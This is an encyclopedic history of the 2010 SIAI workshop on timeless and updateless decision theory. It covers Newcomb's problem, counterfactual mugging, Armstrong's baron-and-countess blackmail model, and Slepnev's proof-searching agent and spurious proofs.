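# The Singularity Institute's 2010 workshop on timeless and updateless decision theory

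## The March 2010 meeting and the theories under discussion

In early March 2010, a small group met in the San Francisco Bay Area for a workshop on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) hosted the workshop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded this nonprofit in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. SIAI wanted to work out how a self-improving AI could be safe, which partly requires knowing how such a machine should make decisions. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, an invitation from around this time, lists research and writing on decision theory first among the institute's current projects.

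Yudkowsky and the computer engineer Wei Dai both came to the workshop with their own theories. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), and Dai had responded with what came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). They had argued for these theories mostly in posts and comments on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009.

### Date, place and participants

No proceedings of the workshop have been found. The best evidence for its date is a LessWrong announcement of a meetup at "SIAI House" at 7 pm on Sunday, 7 March 2010. The organisers said that Yudkowsky, the LessWrong writer Alicorn and SIAI's president, Michael Vassar, would be there, and that Dai, Stuart Armstrong and Nick Tarleton would join them "following our short Decision Theory mini-workshop". The workshop was therefore due to finish by that evening. "Short" and "mini" suggest that it lasted a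 day or a weekend, but nobody seems to have recorded when it began.

The workshop's exact location is also uncertain. Armstrong placed it "at SIAI", which is consistent with the house where the meetup took place but does not prove that the workshop was held there. SIAI had rented a big house in Santa Clara for its 2009 summer programme, but by the time of the call for fellows it had moved on to a "new and better version" of the programme, so it may no longer have been using that house. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, has no entry for the meeting, and the first research workshop it lists dates from November 2012.

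The evidence of attendance is stronger for some people than for others. Two people reported Yudkowsky's participation. Armstrong, a mathematician, wrote up Yudkowsky's model of blackmail from the workshop in *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), and Dai mentioned in a comment that Yudkowsky had given a small presentation. The evidence for Armstrong and Dai is also strong, since the organisers named both in advance and both wrote about the event afterwards. The only evidence for Tarleton, another LessWrong contributor, is the announcement, which predates the workshop, so his attendance is likely but unconfirmed.

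Reports of the workshop also mention Gary Drescher, a computer scientist whose book *Good and Real* (2006) had discussed some of the same ideas, and Vladimir Nesov, who invented one of the thought experiments described below. Neither man's attendance is confirmed. Their absence from the announcement is only weak evidence that they did not attend, because it listed guests for a party, which someone at the workshop could have skipped. Both were certainly part of the group discussing these theories. Drescher had published an objection to TDT a month before the workshop, and in April he sent a new problem to a private mailing list on the subject.

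Dai wrote the only review of the workshop. He found it very enjoyable and thanked SIAI for organizing it, but he left more confused than he had arrived and concluded that he had not been nearly confused enough before. He was therefore staying out of the LessWrong argument about blackmail. He wrote that, unlike Armstrong, he was pretty sure he did not understand Yudkowsky's ideas on it. He had also heard of some very rough notes on related ideas at SIAI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but had been unable to get them. Armstrong replied that Dai might be the wiser of the two. He said he understood certain formal models that resembled the blackmail problem but had only a sloppy grasp of when they applied.

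### Newcomb's problem

This line of work began with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Nozick named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it first.

A predictor with an excellent record has studied you. In front of you are a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

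| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Causal decision theory (CDT), the dominant view among specialists, holds that you should choose the act with the best causal consequences. Your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and whatever it contains, taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky replies on behalf of those who take one box that the rational chooser is the one with a million dollars.

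The retort applies even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose it is right with probability p. People who take one box then average p × $1,000,000, and people who take both average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The first average is larger whenever p exceeds 0.5005. Causal decision theorists accept the arithmetic but say it measures how good the news of your choice would be, when what matters is what your choice causes.

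Yudkowsky kept the causal style of reasoning but changed what the agent takes itself to be deciding. The situation can be drawn as a diagram of causes with arrows between them. A causal decision theorist asks what would happen if the node for the agent's physical act were set directly and everything upstream, including the prediction, stayed the same. TDT adds a node for the abstract calculation that the agent's brain carries out when it decides, which the LessWrong post *Decision theory* describes as a "Platonic mathematical computation". The act depends on the result of that calculation, and so does the prediction, because an accurate predictor must in effect have worked out the same thing. The agent chooses as if it were setting the result everywhere the calculation occurs. An agent following TDT therefore takes one box, since the result "one box" means the opaque box contains a million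 dollars, while "both" means the agent gets only $1,000.

Why bother with the diagram, when one could just choose whatever act goes along with the best outcomes? That simpler rule is evidential decision theory, CDT's traditional rival, and it also favours taking one box. The standard worry about it is a kind of case that Brian Skyrms described in 1980, in a passage that Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* reproduces. Suppose hardening of the arteries comes from a lesion in the artery wall, and the lesion also makes people eat more cholesterol, which does them no harm. Eating Eggs Benedict is then a bad sign about your arteries. Skyrms thought you would be a fool to refuse the eggs on that account, since you either have the lesion or you don't. In the TDT diagram the lesion does not depend on the calculation you run at breakfast, whereas the prediction in Newcomb's problem does. An agent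 can therefore take one box and still eat the eggs. (Not everybody accepts that evidential decision theory gets such cases wrong. Abram Demski of MIRI argued years later that the two traditional theories agree about them.)

### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009, Nesov posted a harder case, *Counterfactual Mugging*, on LessWrong. It involves Omega, a stock character on the site who reliably predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Paying gets you nothing. But Omega adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided you were the sort of person who would pay on tails.

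Before the toss, someone with a policy of paying loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 half the time, for an average gain of $4,950. Someone with a policy of refusing gets nothing either way, so anyone offered the chance to commit to paying in advance should take it. But no one gave you that chance, and you now know the coin came up tails.

An agent following TDT keeps its $100. It recognizes that Omega's prediction and its own decision come from the same calculation. But it has also updated on the result of the coin toss, as a good Bayesian would, so it gives no weight to the heads outcome, the only one in which the prediction could earn it money. The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a later conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, gives this refusal to pay as the reason UDT and its relatives superseded TDT. Demski says there that TDT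 already had the idea of controlling all your instances, and even the idea of controlling your policy, but had not combined them with a refusal to update.

Dai supplied that refusal in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he said he wrote because there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT any time soon. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all your memories and sensory data. The world is a program that calls S, perhaps in several places, and you care about how that program runs. For each possible output, you work out what would happen in the program if S returned that output on input X. Then you return the output with the best result.

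Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a program a few lines long. He swapped the two sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads, and started the AI with $100. If S pays when asked, the AI ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it ends with $100 in both cases. Paying is better on average by the same $4,950. The AI never discards the branch in which nobody asks it for money. That branch is part of the program, and its outcome depends on what S would do in the other branch.

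Dai used a second example to show that an updateless agent doesn't ignore evidence, though it may sound as if it does. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a higher score for more accurate probabilities. An updateless agent looks for the outputs that would score best across all possible orders of drawing. After one red ball, its best answer is 4/9, the same probability a Bayesian would give. The agent treats its response to each draw as part of a plan it evaluates from the start.

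Yudkowsky was impressed. He replied that he had not thought of applying this reasoning to all updating, and that Dai might have solved one of the open problems Yudkowsky had named. He also saw that it had an odd consequence. Suppose a coin toss decides between two worlds. On tails, you wake up in a red room. On heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake up in green ones. You find yourself in a red room. If you reason as though you might have been any of the copies, red is overwhelming evidence for tails, because almost none of the copies see red on heads. An updateless agent acts as if the odds were still even, since each outcome has exactly one red room.

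Dai's algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to logical consequences the agent cannot prove. He acknowledged that he had not explained how this intuition would work, and that he did not know how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

Another, plainer objection is that after tails you are $100 poorer and will never see the benefit. Defenders of UDT reply that agents who pay do better on average over the toss. Which side you take depends on whether you think a choice should be judged by what you know now or by what you knew before you learned anything. The second standard needs a starting point, and in the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski asks which prior the agent should go back to and how much it should pretend not to know. He says he has at times thought that updatelessness was doomed and that he would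 have to find some other argument for paying.

### The debate in February 2010

Each theory drew criticism in the month before the workshop. On 4 February, Drescher objected in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) that Yudkowsky has the agent treat its choice as determining every computation that depends on the agent's own, but gives no workable account of what it means for one mathematical fact to depend on another. If logical implication were enough for dependence, an agent that sees a full box and knows Omega filled it by a rule combining Omega's prediction with some digit of pi could infer that choosing differently would change the digit.

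Drescher then raised the same worry about UDT. Dai's method starts from a program describing the world, in which the predictor examines S, the code the agent is running. But one could write a second program in which the predictor examines a fixed copy of that code, S1. Because S and S1 are the same, the two programs differ only in what would have happened had S returned something else, and in the second the agent does better by taking both boxes. Somebody objected that these were two different problems, and that the choice between them belonged to the description of the puzzle. Drescher answered that the physical set-up is identical, and that working out what would follow from a different choice is the main thing a decision theory is for, so the description can't settle it in advance. This seems right, and it applies to both theories. Dai's program for Newcomb's problem gives the answer he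 wanted partly because he wrote it in a way that already links the prediction to the choice.

Dai himself found a separate fault in UDT. He had assumed that if an agent chose the best output for whichever input it received, its choices across all inputs would form the best overall plan. *UDT1.01*, a later series on the theory, quotes him admitting this assumption and announcing an apparent counterexample, which he published on 18 February, less than three weeks before the workshop.

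Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks a letter, A or B, without talking to the other. Omega rewards both copies only if the letters differ.

Under the original theory, now called UDT1, the copy that sees a 1 considers what would follow from S returning A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2. If the agent thinks the two outputs will match, since the same code produces both, then neither A nor B leads to a reward. If it thinks the outputs will differ, both do. Either way, A and B come out equal, so the agent has to fall back on some arbitrary rule, such as taking the first letter of the alphabet. The copy that sees a 2 is in the same position and uses the same rule, so both choose A and get no reward.

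What they need is to choose a policy, a complete rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Here there are only four.

| If you see 1 | If you see 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | No reward |
| A | B | Reward |
| B | A | Reward |
| B | B | No reward |

Under the repaired theory, UDT1.1, each copy compares the four policies before using its number. Two policies tie for best, so the copies still need an arbitrary rule to break the tie. Such a rule made them fail when they applied it to letters, but applying it to policies lets them coordinate. If the rule favours whichever policy comes first alphabetically, both copies settle on "A for 1, B for 2", because they run the same comparison and neither has yet used its number. Each copy then looks up its own number and acts on the policy.

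McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put the procedure in symbols. Let f be a policy and E a possible history of the world programs the agent cares about. M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The expected utility of the policy is then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over all the histories. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total, and when input X arrives it returns f*(X). Since the calculation of f* makes no use of X, the agent needs to do it only once. It could be a very long calculation, though. With two observations and two actions there are four policies, and with twenty observations there are already more than a million.

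Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault, but said he did not understand it well enough to be sure. His repair also depends heavily on the copies being identical. If Omega labels the players with a spade and a club instead of numbers, and the players run different programs, neither knows how the other represents the two symbols or which it would put first. They may then break the tie in opposite ways, even if they want the same thing. At the workshop, Yudkowsky discussed a blackmailer and his victim, who want different things.

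## Blackmail between agents that can model each other

Blackmail is the only problem that anyone is known to have presented at the workshop, and the record of it is second-hand. Armstrong wrote it up within days in *The Blackmail Equation*, calling it Yudkowsky's model "filtered through my own understanding". He thanked Yudkowsky for his help, but Yudkowsky objected to part of the post in the comments. The post is therefore good evidence of the model, but weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky concluded from it.

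### The baron's four tactics

Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair. The baron can reveal it or stay silent, and the countess can pay him or refuse. If the affair comes out, each of them loses 100 units of utility, a measure of how much someone values an outcome. If she pays, 10 units pass from her to him. His payoff comes first in each cell.

| | She pays | She refuses |
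|---|---|---|
| He reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| He stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Revealing the affair costs the baron 100 whatever the countess does. If he waited for her decision and then did what was best for him, he would always stay silent, and she could safely refuse. To get any money, he has to choose a tactic, a rule set in advance for how he will respond to each thing she might do.

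To choose the best tactic, the baron has to predict the countess, who is also predicting him, and this could go on forever. He avoids the regress by asking, for each tactic he considers, what she would do if she already knew it was his. She would then only have to compare two numbers.

| Tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her payoff from paying | Her payoff from refusing | Her best reply | His payoff |
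|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | −10 | −100 | Pay | 10 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | −110 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | −110 | −100 | Refuse | −100 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | −10 | 0 | Refuse | 0 |

Blackmail is the only tactic that earns the baron anything, so he uses it and the countess pays. Since he never has to carry out the threat, Armstrong says, it doesn't matter how much carrying it out would hurt him. He could threaten to burn down his own palace as well, if he could commit to doing it. This reasoning depends on the baron being sure that she will pay. If he thinks she will pay with probability q, blackmail earns him 10q − 100(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above about 0.91. If he also threatened to burn the palace, q would have to be higher.

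Armstrong later added the two players to his post as short programs, each with access to the other's source code. The baron's program runs the countess's program once for each of the four tactics, supplying the tactic as a known fact. Her program then doesn't have to run his, so the regress stops. When the countess makes her real decision, she hasn't been given the tactic, so she runs the baron's program until it returns "blackmail", accepts that as fixed, and pays.

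### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky said that the baron has a "superior epistemic vantage". A player has this over another player if he can choose a tactic that depends on what the other does, and correctly believes that the other treats that tactic as a fixed fact.

As one commenter noticed, "epistemic" is an odd word for this advantage, since the countess has the baron's source code and predicts him perfectly. The baron has the advantage because he can make his action depend on hers, while she can only pay or refuse.

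In this set-up, two players can't both hold the vantage over each other. The baron has it only if the countess takes his tactic as given and picks her best reply. If she instead chooses her tactic by asking how he would respond to each option, his assumption about her is wrong and he loses the vantage. She loses it in the same way if he does this. A third party could still hold it over the baron. Armstrong imagines the countess's brother, an archduke, promising to shoot the baron if he adopts the blackmail or blabbermouth tactic. The baron has to take that promise as given and choose a harmless tactic.

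The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over you. It decides whether to fill the opaque box based on what you will do, and you have to accept that rule when you choose. You can't change this by saying "I'll take one box only if you drop that rule".

Being on the lower side can leave a player better off, as Armstrong showed on 10 March in a follow-up, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2010), which credits Yudkowsky with the whole method. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so standard game theory has both of them defect. But a baron with the superior vantage can adopt the tactic of copying the countess. She then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting,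 so she cooperates, and both get 3 instead of the 1 they would have got without the vantage.

Armstrong next gives each of them a nuclear bomb, which is infinitely bad for both if either sets it off. The baron's best tactic is now to defect if she cooperates and to use the bomb if she does anything else. She cooperates and gets 0, while he gets 5. He has the same advantage as before, but now he can threaten her with the bomb.

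Armstrong admitted he had simplified a good deal. In a footnote he called his argument that two players can't both hold the vantage "a lie", and said the true version would be tedious and tricky to spell out. The countess may imagine the baron choosing differently, as long as both of them know this won't affect her decision. She may even have a dozen other options, if both know she can't use them. He also warned that his programs do badly against agents in general and may loop forever. The baron's program has instructions only for a countess who accepts his tactic as a fixed fact.

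### Why doesn't the countess commit first?

The commenter FAWS asked why the countess couldn't already have committed never to give in to blackmail. Suppose she has, and the baron knows it. Blackmail and blabbermouth now each give him −100, because she will refuse and he will have to reveal the affair. Anti-blackmail and not-a-word both give him 0, so he makes no threat and she keeps her money. The payoffs are the same as before, but this time he has to take her behaviour as given.

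The payoffs don't determine whether the baron or the countess is the blackmailer. Revealing the secret hurts both equally, and another commenter pointed out that after paying, the countess could blackmail the baron to get her money back, and so on indefinitely.

The problem is easier to see if each player's choice is whether to make a commitment.

| | She pays if he threatens her | She never pays |
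|---|---|---|
| He threatens her | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| He makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither player would gain by changing course alone. In one, he threatens and she pays, and in the other, she never pays and he makes no threat. The payoffs alone don't determine which of the two occurs.

One commenter thought that whoever commits first wins. Once the baron has publicly bound himself to reveal the affair, the countess gains nothing by binding herself to refuse, since she expects him to go through with it anyway. Another replied that nobody commits "first" if each player's source code already determines what they will do. On this view, the countess's refusal is a fact about her code, and all she can do at a particular moment is show it to the baron. A third commenter advised doing whatever you wish you had committed yourself to do. If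 the countess follows this policy, the baron will see it in her code and won't bother to threaten her. UDT uses similar reasoning in counterfactual mugging, where the agent pays although it never promised to.

But the baron can follow the same advice. He may wish he had committed to making the threat whatever she does, because a countess who saw this might give in. If her reasoning leads her to refuse and his leads him to threaten, the affair becomes public and they lose 100 each. One commenter called this a "precommitment arms race".

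FAWS suggested that the countess pay a blackmailer only if he would threaten even someone he knew would refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made him that way. This removes the reward for turning yourself into a reckless blackmailer, but it requires the countess to know how the baron came to be the way he is.

Yudkowsky thought the countess could simply refuse to pay, whatever the baron did, and that if this sent the baron into an infinite loop, it wasn't really her problem. In his original post, Armstrong had asked whether she could raise herself to a superior vantage over the baron, and had answered "Alas no". Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this "just wasn't a conclusion of the workshop". He said the workshop's point was only that a countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed, and that nobody had said she couldn't raise herself up.

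Yudkowsky wrote that comment. The commenter mentions speaking at the workshop, and another participant in the exchange addresses "Eliezer" as the person who told Armstrong that he had misunderstood. Armstrong replied that he had oversimplified the point but not misunderstood it. He meant that a countess who truly treats the baron's tactic as fixed can't also stop treating it as fixed. He then revised the post to claim only that two players can't both hold the vantage over each other.

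The comment is also the closest thing to a first-hand record of what Yudkowsky proposed at the workshop. In it, he recalls saying there that the most likely resolution was "respond to offers, not to threats".

Another commenter complained that Armstrong had assumed away most of the difficulty, because it is extremely hard to convince people that you will do something you would clearly rather not do, such as ruining yourself because someone refused to pay you. Armstrong did state this assumption openly, since his conditions include that the baron can commit himself and that the countess finds this plausible. When the players are AIs, he has them exchange source code instead. This explains how the countess could know the baron's tactic, but not why the baron would have a program that carries out a threat after it has failed.

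One commenter in the thread suggested that the baron could rewrite his own code before making the threat. The commenter thought that a wise countess would then refuse to pay, and that the baron would foresee this and leave his code alone. But that assumes her commitment takes precedence over his, which is the point in dispute. The threat doesn't need to be very credible, either. If paying guarantees silence, a countess who considers only the current threat does better to pay whenever refusing carries more than a 10% chance of exposure.

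The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a 2018 critique of later work by Yudkowsky, lists blackmail among the standard examples of situations where it is better to be irrational. On that view, a countess who stubbornly refuses is better off than a rational one, but this doesn't make refusing rational. Yudkowsky's side replies that if refusing keeps blackmailers away, a good decision theory should tell her to refuse. One of Armstrong's commenters cited Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* in support, saying that it favours ignoring threats in a world where everyone can see what everyone else is like.

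### Telling blackmail from trade

An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule has to know which proposals are threats. If it treats too many proposals as threats, it will turn down good trades. Someone in the thread remarked that no existing decision algorithm could reliably respond to offers but not to threats.

Ravid and Raemon explain in *Blackmail / Extortion* that blackmail, strictly speaking, is a threat to reveal information, while extortion is getting something from people by any kind of threat. Most of the LessWrong discussion used "blackmail" for both.

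Nesov tried to define blackmail in December 2010, in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*. He started from the "default", what would have happened if the other person had left you alone. A blackmailer makes you choose between two options that are both worse for you than the default, while a trade gives you options that are better. But by the time you are deciding how to respond, the default is no longer possible, and Nesov asked what makes this one impossible outcome special. Without some answer, he wrote, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, so not blowing up your car would count as a charitable gift.

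He suspected that "blackmail" is just what it feels like to have an intuition against cooperating without seeing the reasons for it. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" still relies on intuition to decide what counts as blackmail. He thought a formal definition might treat as the default the outcome in which the other agent spends fewer resources on influencing you, but said he did not see this clearly.

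One commenter proposed distinguishing blackmail from trade by asking what the other person would do if they didn't think of you as someone who responds to incentives. Suppose a child is drowning and a bystander wants $1,000 from you to save it. This is blackmail if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing, and trade if he would otherwise have let it drown. The commenter noted the unpleasant consequence that people would have a reason to make themselves crueller, so that their threats would count as offers. Another objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" could be almost anything, so it is unclear what to imagine when applying the test.

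Armstrong ran into the same difficulty in July 2013, when he asked for borderline cases in *Semi-open thread: blackmail*. In his example, someone agrees to make you a car for £100, and the contract doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150. You prefer black, and the seller threatens to paint the car green, at a huge loss, unless you pay another £10. A reader said this was blackmail because the seller would have no reason to use green paint if you were a rock. Armstrong asked what would happen if the rock automatically offered £10 in response to every such threat. The threat would then earn the seller £10 even from a rock, so the test only works if you have already decided how a rock behaves.

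His most precise attempt is in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, where the extorter either accepts the default or makes a threat, and the victim either surrenders or resists. For this to be extortion, four things must be true:

- Surrender is the best outcome for the extorter.
- The victim likes surrender less than the default.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either dropping it or accepting the default.
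- The victim also prefers the default to having the threat carried out.

The baron and the countess meet all four conditions if the default is that he stays silent and she keeps her money. But suppose the baron says he was planning to confess anyway. If that is the default, the countess starts at −100, and paying raises her to −10. She prefers surrender to the default, so the second condition fails and the baron is selling her a service.

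Armstrong gives examples of real disputes over what counts as the default, including the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans thought the default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought a country could by default station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. He concluded that people need to settle on some default, but that choosing exactly the right one matters less because they can adjust to it once they know it. This may help people who share customs, but it doesn't tell an AI which default to use with a stranger.

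*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, so payoffs alone can't distinguish the two. It looks for the difference in other factors, such as the signals a threat sends to other people. In *Blackmail, continued* (2014), Armstrong still considered it a good rule for one person to resist blackmail publicly, even if blackmail was hard to define, but he worried about threats against whole groups. His example was American prosecutors who threaten defendants with enormous sentences to make them accept lesser charges. The threat works only if a few defendants who refuse get such sentences.

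Armstrong later focused on the audience in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. An extorter with twenty victims may be glad if one resists, because punishing that one frightens the other nineteen, so even a victim known never to pay is not safe. By contrast, someone who wrecks a business deal to get better terms, which Armstrong calls brinksmanship, scares off future partners. A reader applied the distinction to a dominant retailer that buys only from suppliers offering extremely low prices. Armstrong thought this was closer to extortion, since the suppliers can't afford to walk away, and the reader asked for more rigorous definitions of both terms. Armstrong found that with two players and no audience, as with the baron and the countess, extortion and brinksmanship are essentially the same and there is no "best behaviour".

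## Two problems from the mailing list: choosing by proof, and simulating the predictor

By April 2010, the month after the workshop, some of the people working on these theories were writing on a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. The name and timing suggest that the list grew out of the workshop, but no source confirms this. The earliest message with a known date is the one Drescher sent that April. One member called the list the "SIAI DT list", so it had some connection with the institute, although one of its leading contributors said that SIAI did not fund him.

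Drescher, Dai, Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev all posted on the mailing list. Nobody has published a full list of members, and even the members may not have been sure who belonged, since one person accepted an invitation and then forgot joining. In May 2011, Slepnev asked LessWrong readers whether the group should keep working as "a small clique" or move its discussions to the public site. A commenter who favoured moving said the list could go weeks or a month without an email. By May 2014 the list was dormant, according to a comment on *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*.

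Outsiders know the list's work mainly from what its members reposted. The two best-known pieces are Slepnev's design for an agent that chooses by searching for proofs, and a problem from Drescher that such an agent gets wrong. Nothing indicates that anyone raised either at the workshop.

### Slepnev's proof-searching agent

Dai's UDT relied on a "mathematical intuition" that he had left unexplained. Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, showed that in simple cases an agent could use ordinary proofs instead. He emailed the idea to the list and in August 2010 posted an expanded version, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*.

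In his set-up, the world is a program, world(), that returns a payoff. The agent is another program, agent(), that returns a number that represents an action. Nothing is random, and the agent can read the source code of both programs. Newcomb's problem then takes a few lines of code. In this slightly rewritten version, 1 means taking the opaque box alone and 2 means taking both.

```
def world():
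    opaque  = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    visible = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0      # the choice
    return opaque + visible
```

The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", where A is an action and U is a payoff. It then returns the A from the theorem with the largest U.

Two of these theorems are easy to prove. If agent() returns 1, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 and the visible money stays on the table, so world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the opaque box is empty and world() returns 1,000. The agent can prove this without looking at its own code, only at the places where world() calls it. It returns 1 and gets the million. A causal decision theorist would vary the choice while keeping the prediction fixed, but the proof search can't do that because world() calls the same program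 for both.

The agent is deterministic and returns 1, so "agent()==2" is false. In logic, a false statement implies anything, so "If agent() returns 2, world() returns a billion" is true. Why doesn't the agent prove this and take both boxes?

If the agent found a proof that taking both boxes pays $1 billion, it would have proved two different payoffs for that choice, $1,000 and $1 billion. Both can't be right, so it could conclude that it doesn't take both boxes. But it does take both boxes, because $1 billion is the largest payoff it has found, so its proof system has proved something false. This can't happen if the system is sound, so the agent never finds the proof and continues to treat taking both boxes as a real possibility worth exactly $1,000.

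One reader of the post wondered why the agent, having found the two theorems, couldn't work out that 1 is the better action, conclude that it won't return 2, and so reach the contradiction. The reader then realized that to conclude it will return 1, the agent must prove that no theorem with a higher payoff will turn up, which requires proving that its own proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

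Slepnev thought this gave "could" a workable meaning. An agent can know its own code perfectly and still consider actions it won't take. Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI later described proof search as one of two attempts to formalize "counterpossibles", claims about what would follow from something logically impossible.

The method deals only with an agent's questions about its own actions, and Slepnev said it would fail miserably if one agent used it to reason about another. It is also far too slow to use. A commenter doubted that a literal search through all proofs could finish even on this toy version of Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev agreed that it was "completely impractical".

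### Ambient control

Slepnev claimed credit only for the specific formalization. He said it built on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which built on Dai's UDT, which built on Yudkowsky's TDT.

Nesov explained ambient control in September 2010, in *Controlling Constant Programs*. He replaced the predictor's call to agent() with a call to agent2(), a program that always gives the same answer as agent() but may be written differently. An agent that looked for its own name in the code would now think it controlled only the choice. But an agent that can prove that agent() and agent2() return the same number can still derive the old theorems, so it still takes one box. Nesov thought a problem shouldn't specify what depends on the agent. The agent should work that out from the definitions, and it may find that it controls the world through parts of them where it doesn't seem to appear.

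This partly answers Drescher's objection from February, that UDT's answer changes if the predictor examines a fixed copy of the agent's code. A proof-searching agent gives the same answer in both cases, because it is easy to prove that a program and its copy return the same thing. The answer now depends on what the agent can prove rather than on how the problem is written.

According to Nesov, Slepnev first devised the algorithm to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and only afterwards turned it into a general method.

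### Spurious proofs

The argument that Slepnev's agent avoids contradiction shows that whatever the agent proves about the action it takes is true. It shows much less about the actions the agent rejects. A commenter on his post gave the example of an agent that proves "action 1 leads to 5" and "action 2 leads to 1,000", then takes action 2 and gets 1,000. The theorem about action 1 is also true, but only because the agent never takes action 1, so it doesn't follow that action 1 would have led to 5 in any ordinary sense.

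The commenter didn't think this would hurt Slepnev's agent unless the world was so complicated that the proofs became too long, but thought it could hurt an agent that used probabilities. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent's mathematical intuition assigns a 99% probability to action 1 yielding only 1. The agent takes action 2. Because it never takes action 1, its false-looking belief about action 1 is logically true, so nobody could catch the fault by checking the agent's beliefs for false statements.

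Proofs can go wrong in the same way. Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss the standard example, the five-and-ten problem, in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of what each choice would yield and takes whichever the proof favours. Consider this statement:

*Taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields $0.*

If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because the agent never takes the $10. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. A proof therefore exists, and an agent that acts on it takes the $5. Such a proof, called spurious, contains no error but is valid only because the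 agent believes it.

Slepnev's original agent is partly protected from spurious proofs because it collects all the theorems it can find before choosing. Even if it found the spurious proof, it would also find the very short proof that taking the $10 yields $10, and it would take the $10 because 10 is more than 5. The argument from Löb's theorem then fails, because it requires that finding the spurious proof make the agent take the $5. The agent loses this protection if it acts on the first comparison it finds, or if the proof about the $10 is too long for it to find. In March 2012, Slepnev published an example in which an agent that accepts proofs from another program chooses the worse action because that program gives it a valid but spurious proof.

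One repair, from the comments on Nesov's post, is for the agent to immediately take any action it proves it will not take. People on LessWrong came to call this "playing chicken with the universe". The agent never has to follow through, because a sound system can't prove something that the agent would then make false. The rule also prevents the agent from proving both a true payoff and a spurious one for the same action, since the two together would show that it doesn't take that action. The rule doesn't help when the true payoff has no proof, as in Drescher's problem.

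### Agent simulates predictor

Drescher sent the "agent simulates predictor" (ASP) problem to the mailing list in April 2010, and Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011 with Drescher's permission. Drescher commented there that Dai and others had already discussed prisoner's dilemma cases with a similar difficulty, and that he had distilled them into ASP.

The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor is much weaker than the agent. It can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, much as you might predict a chess champion's next move in a won position without being able to play like one. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

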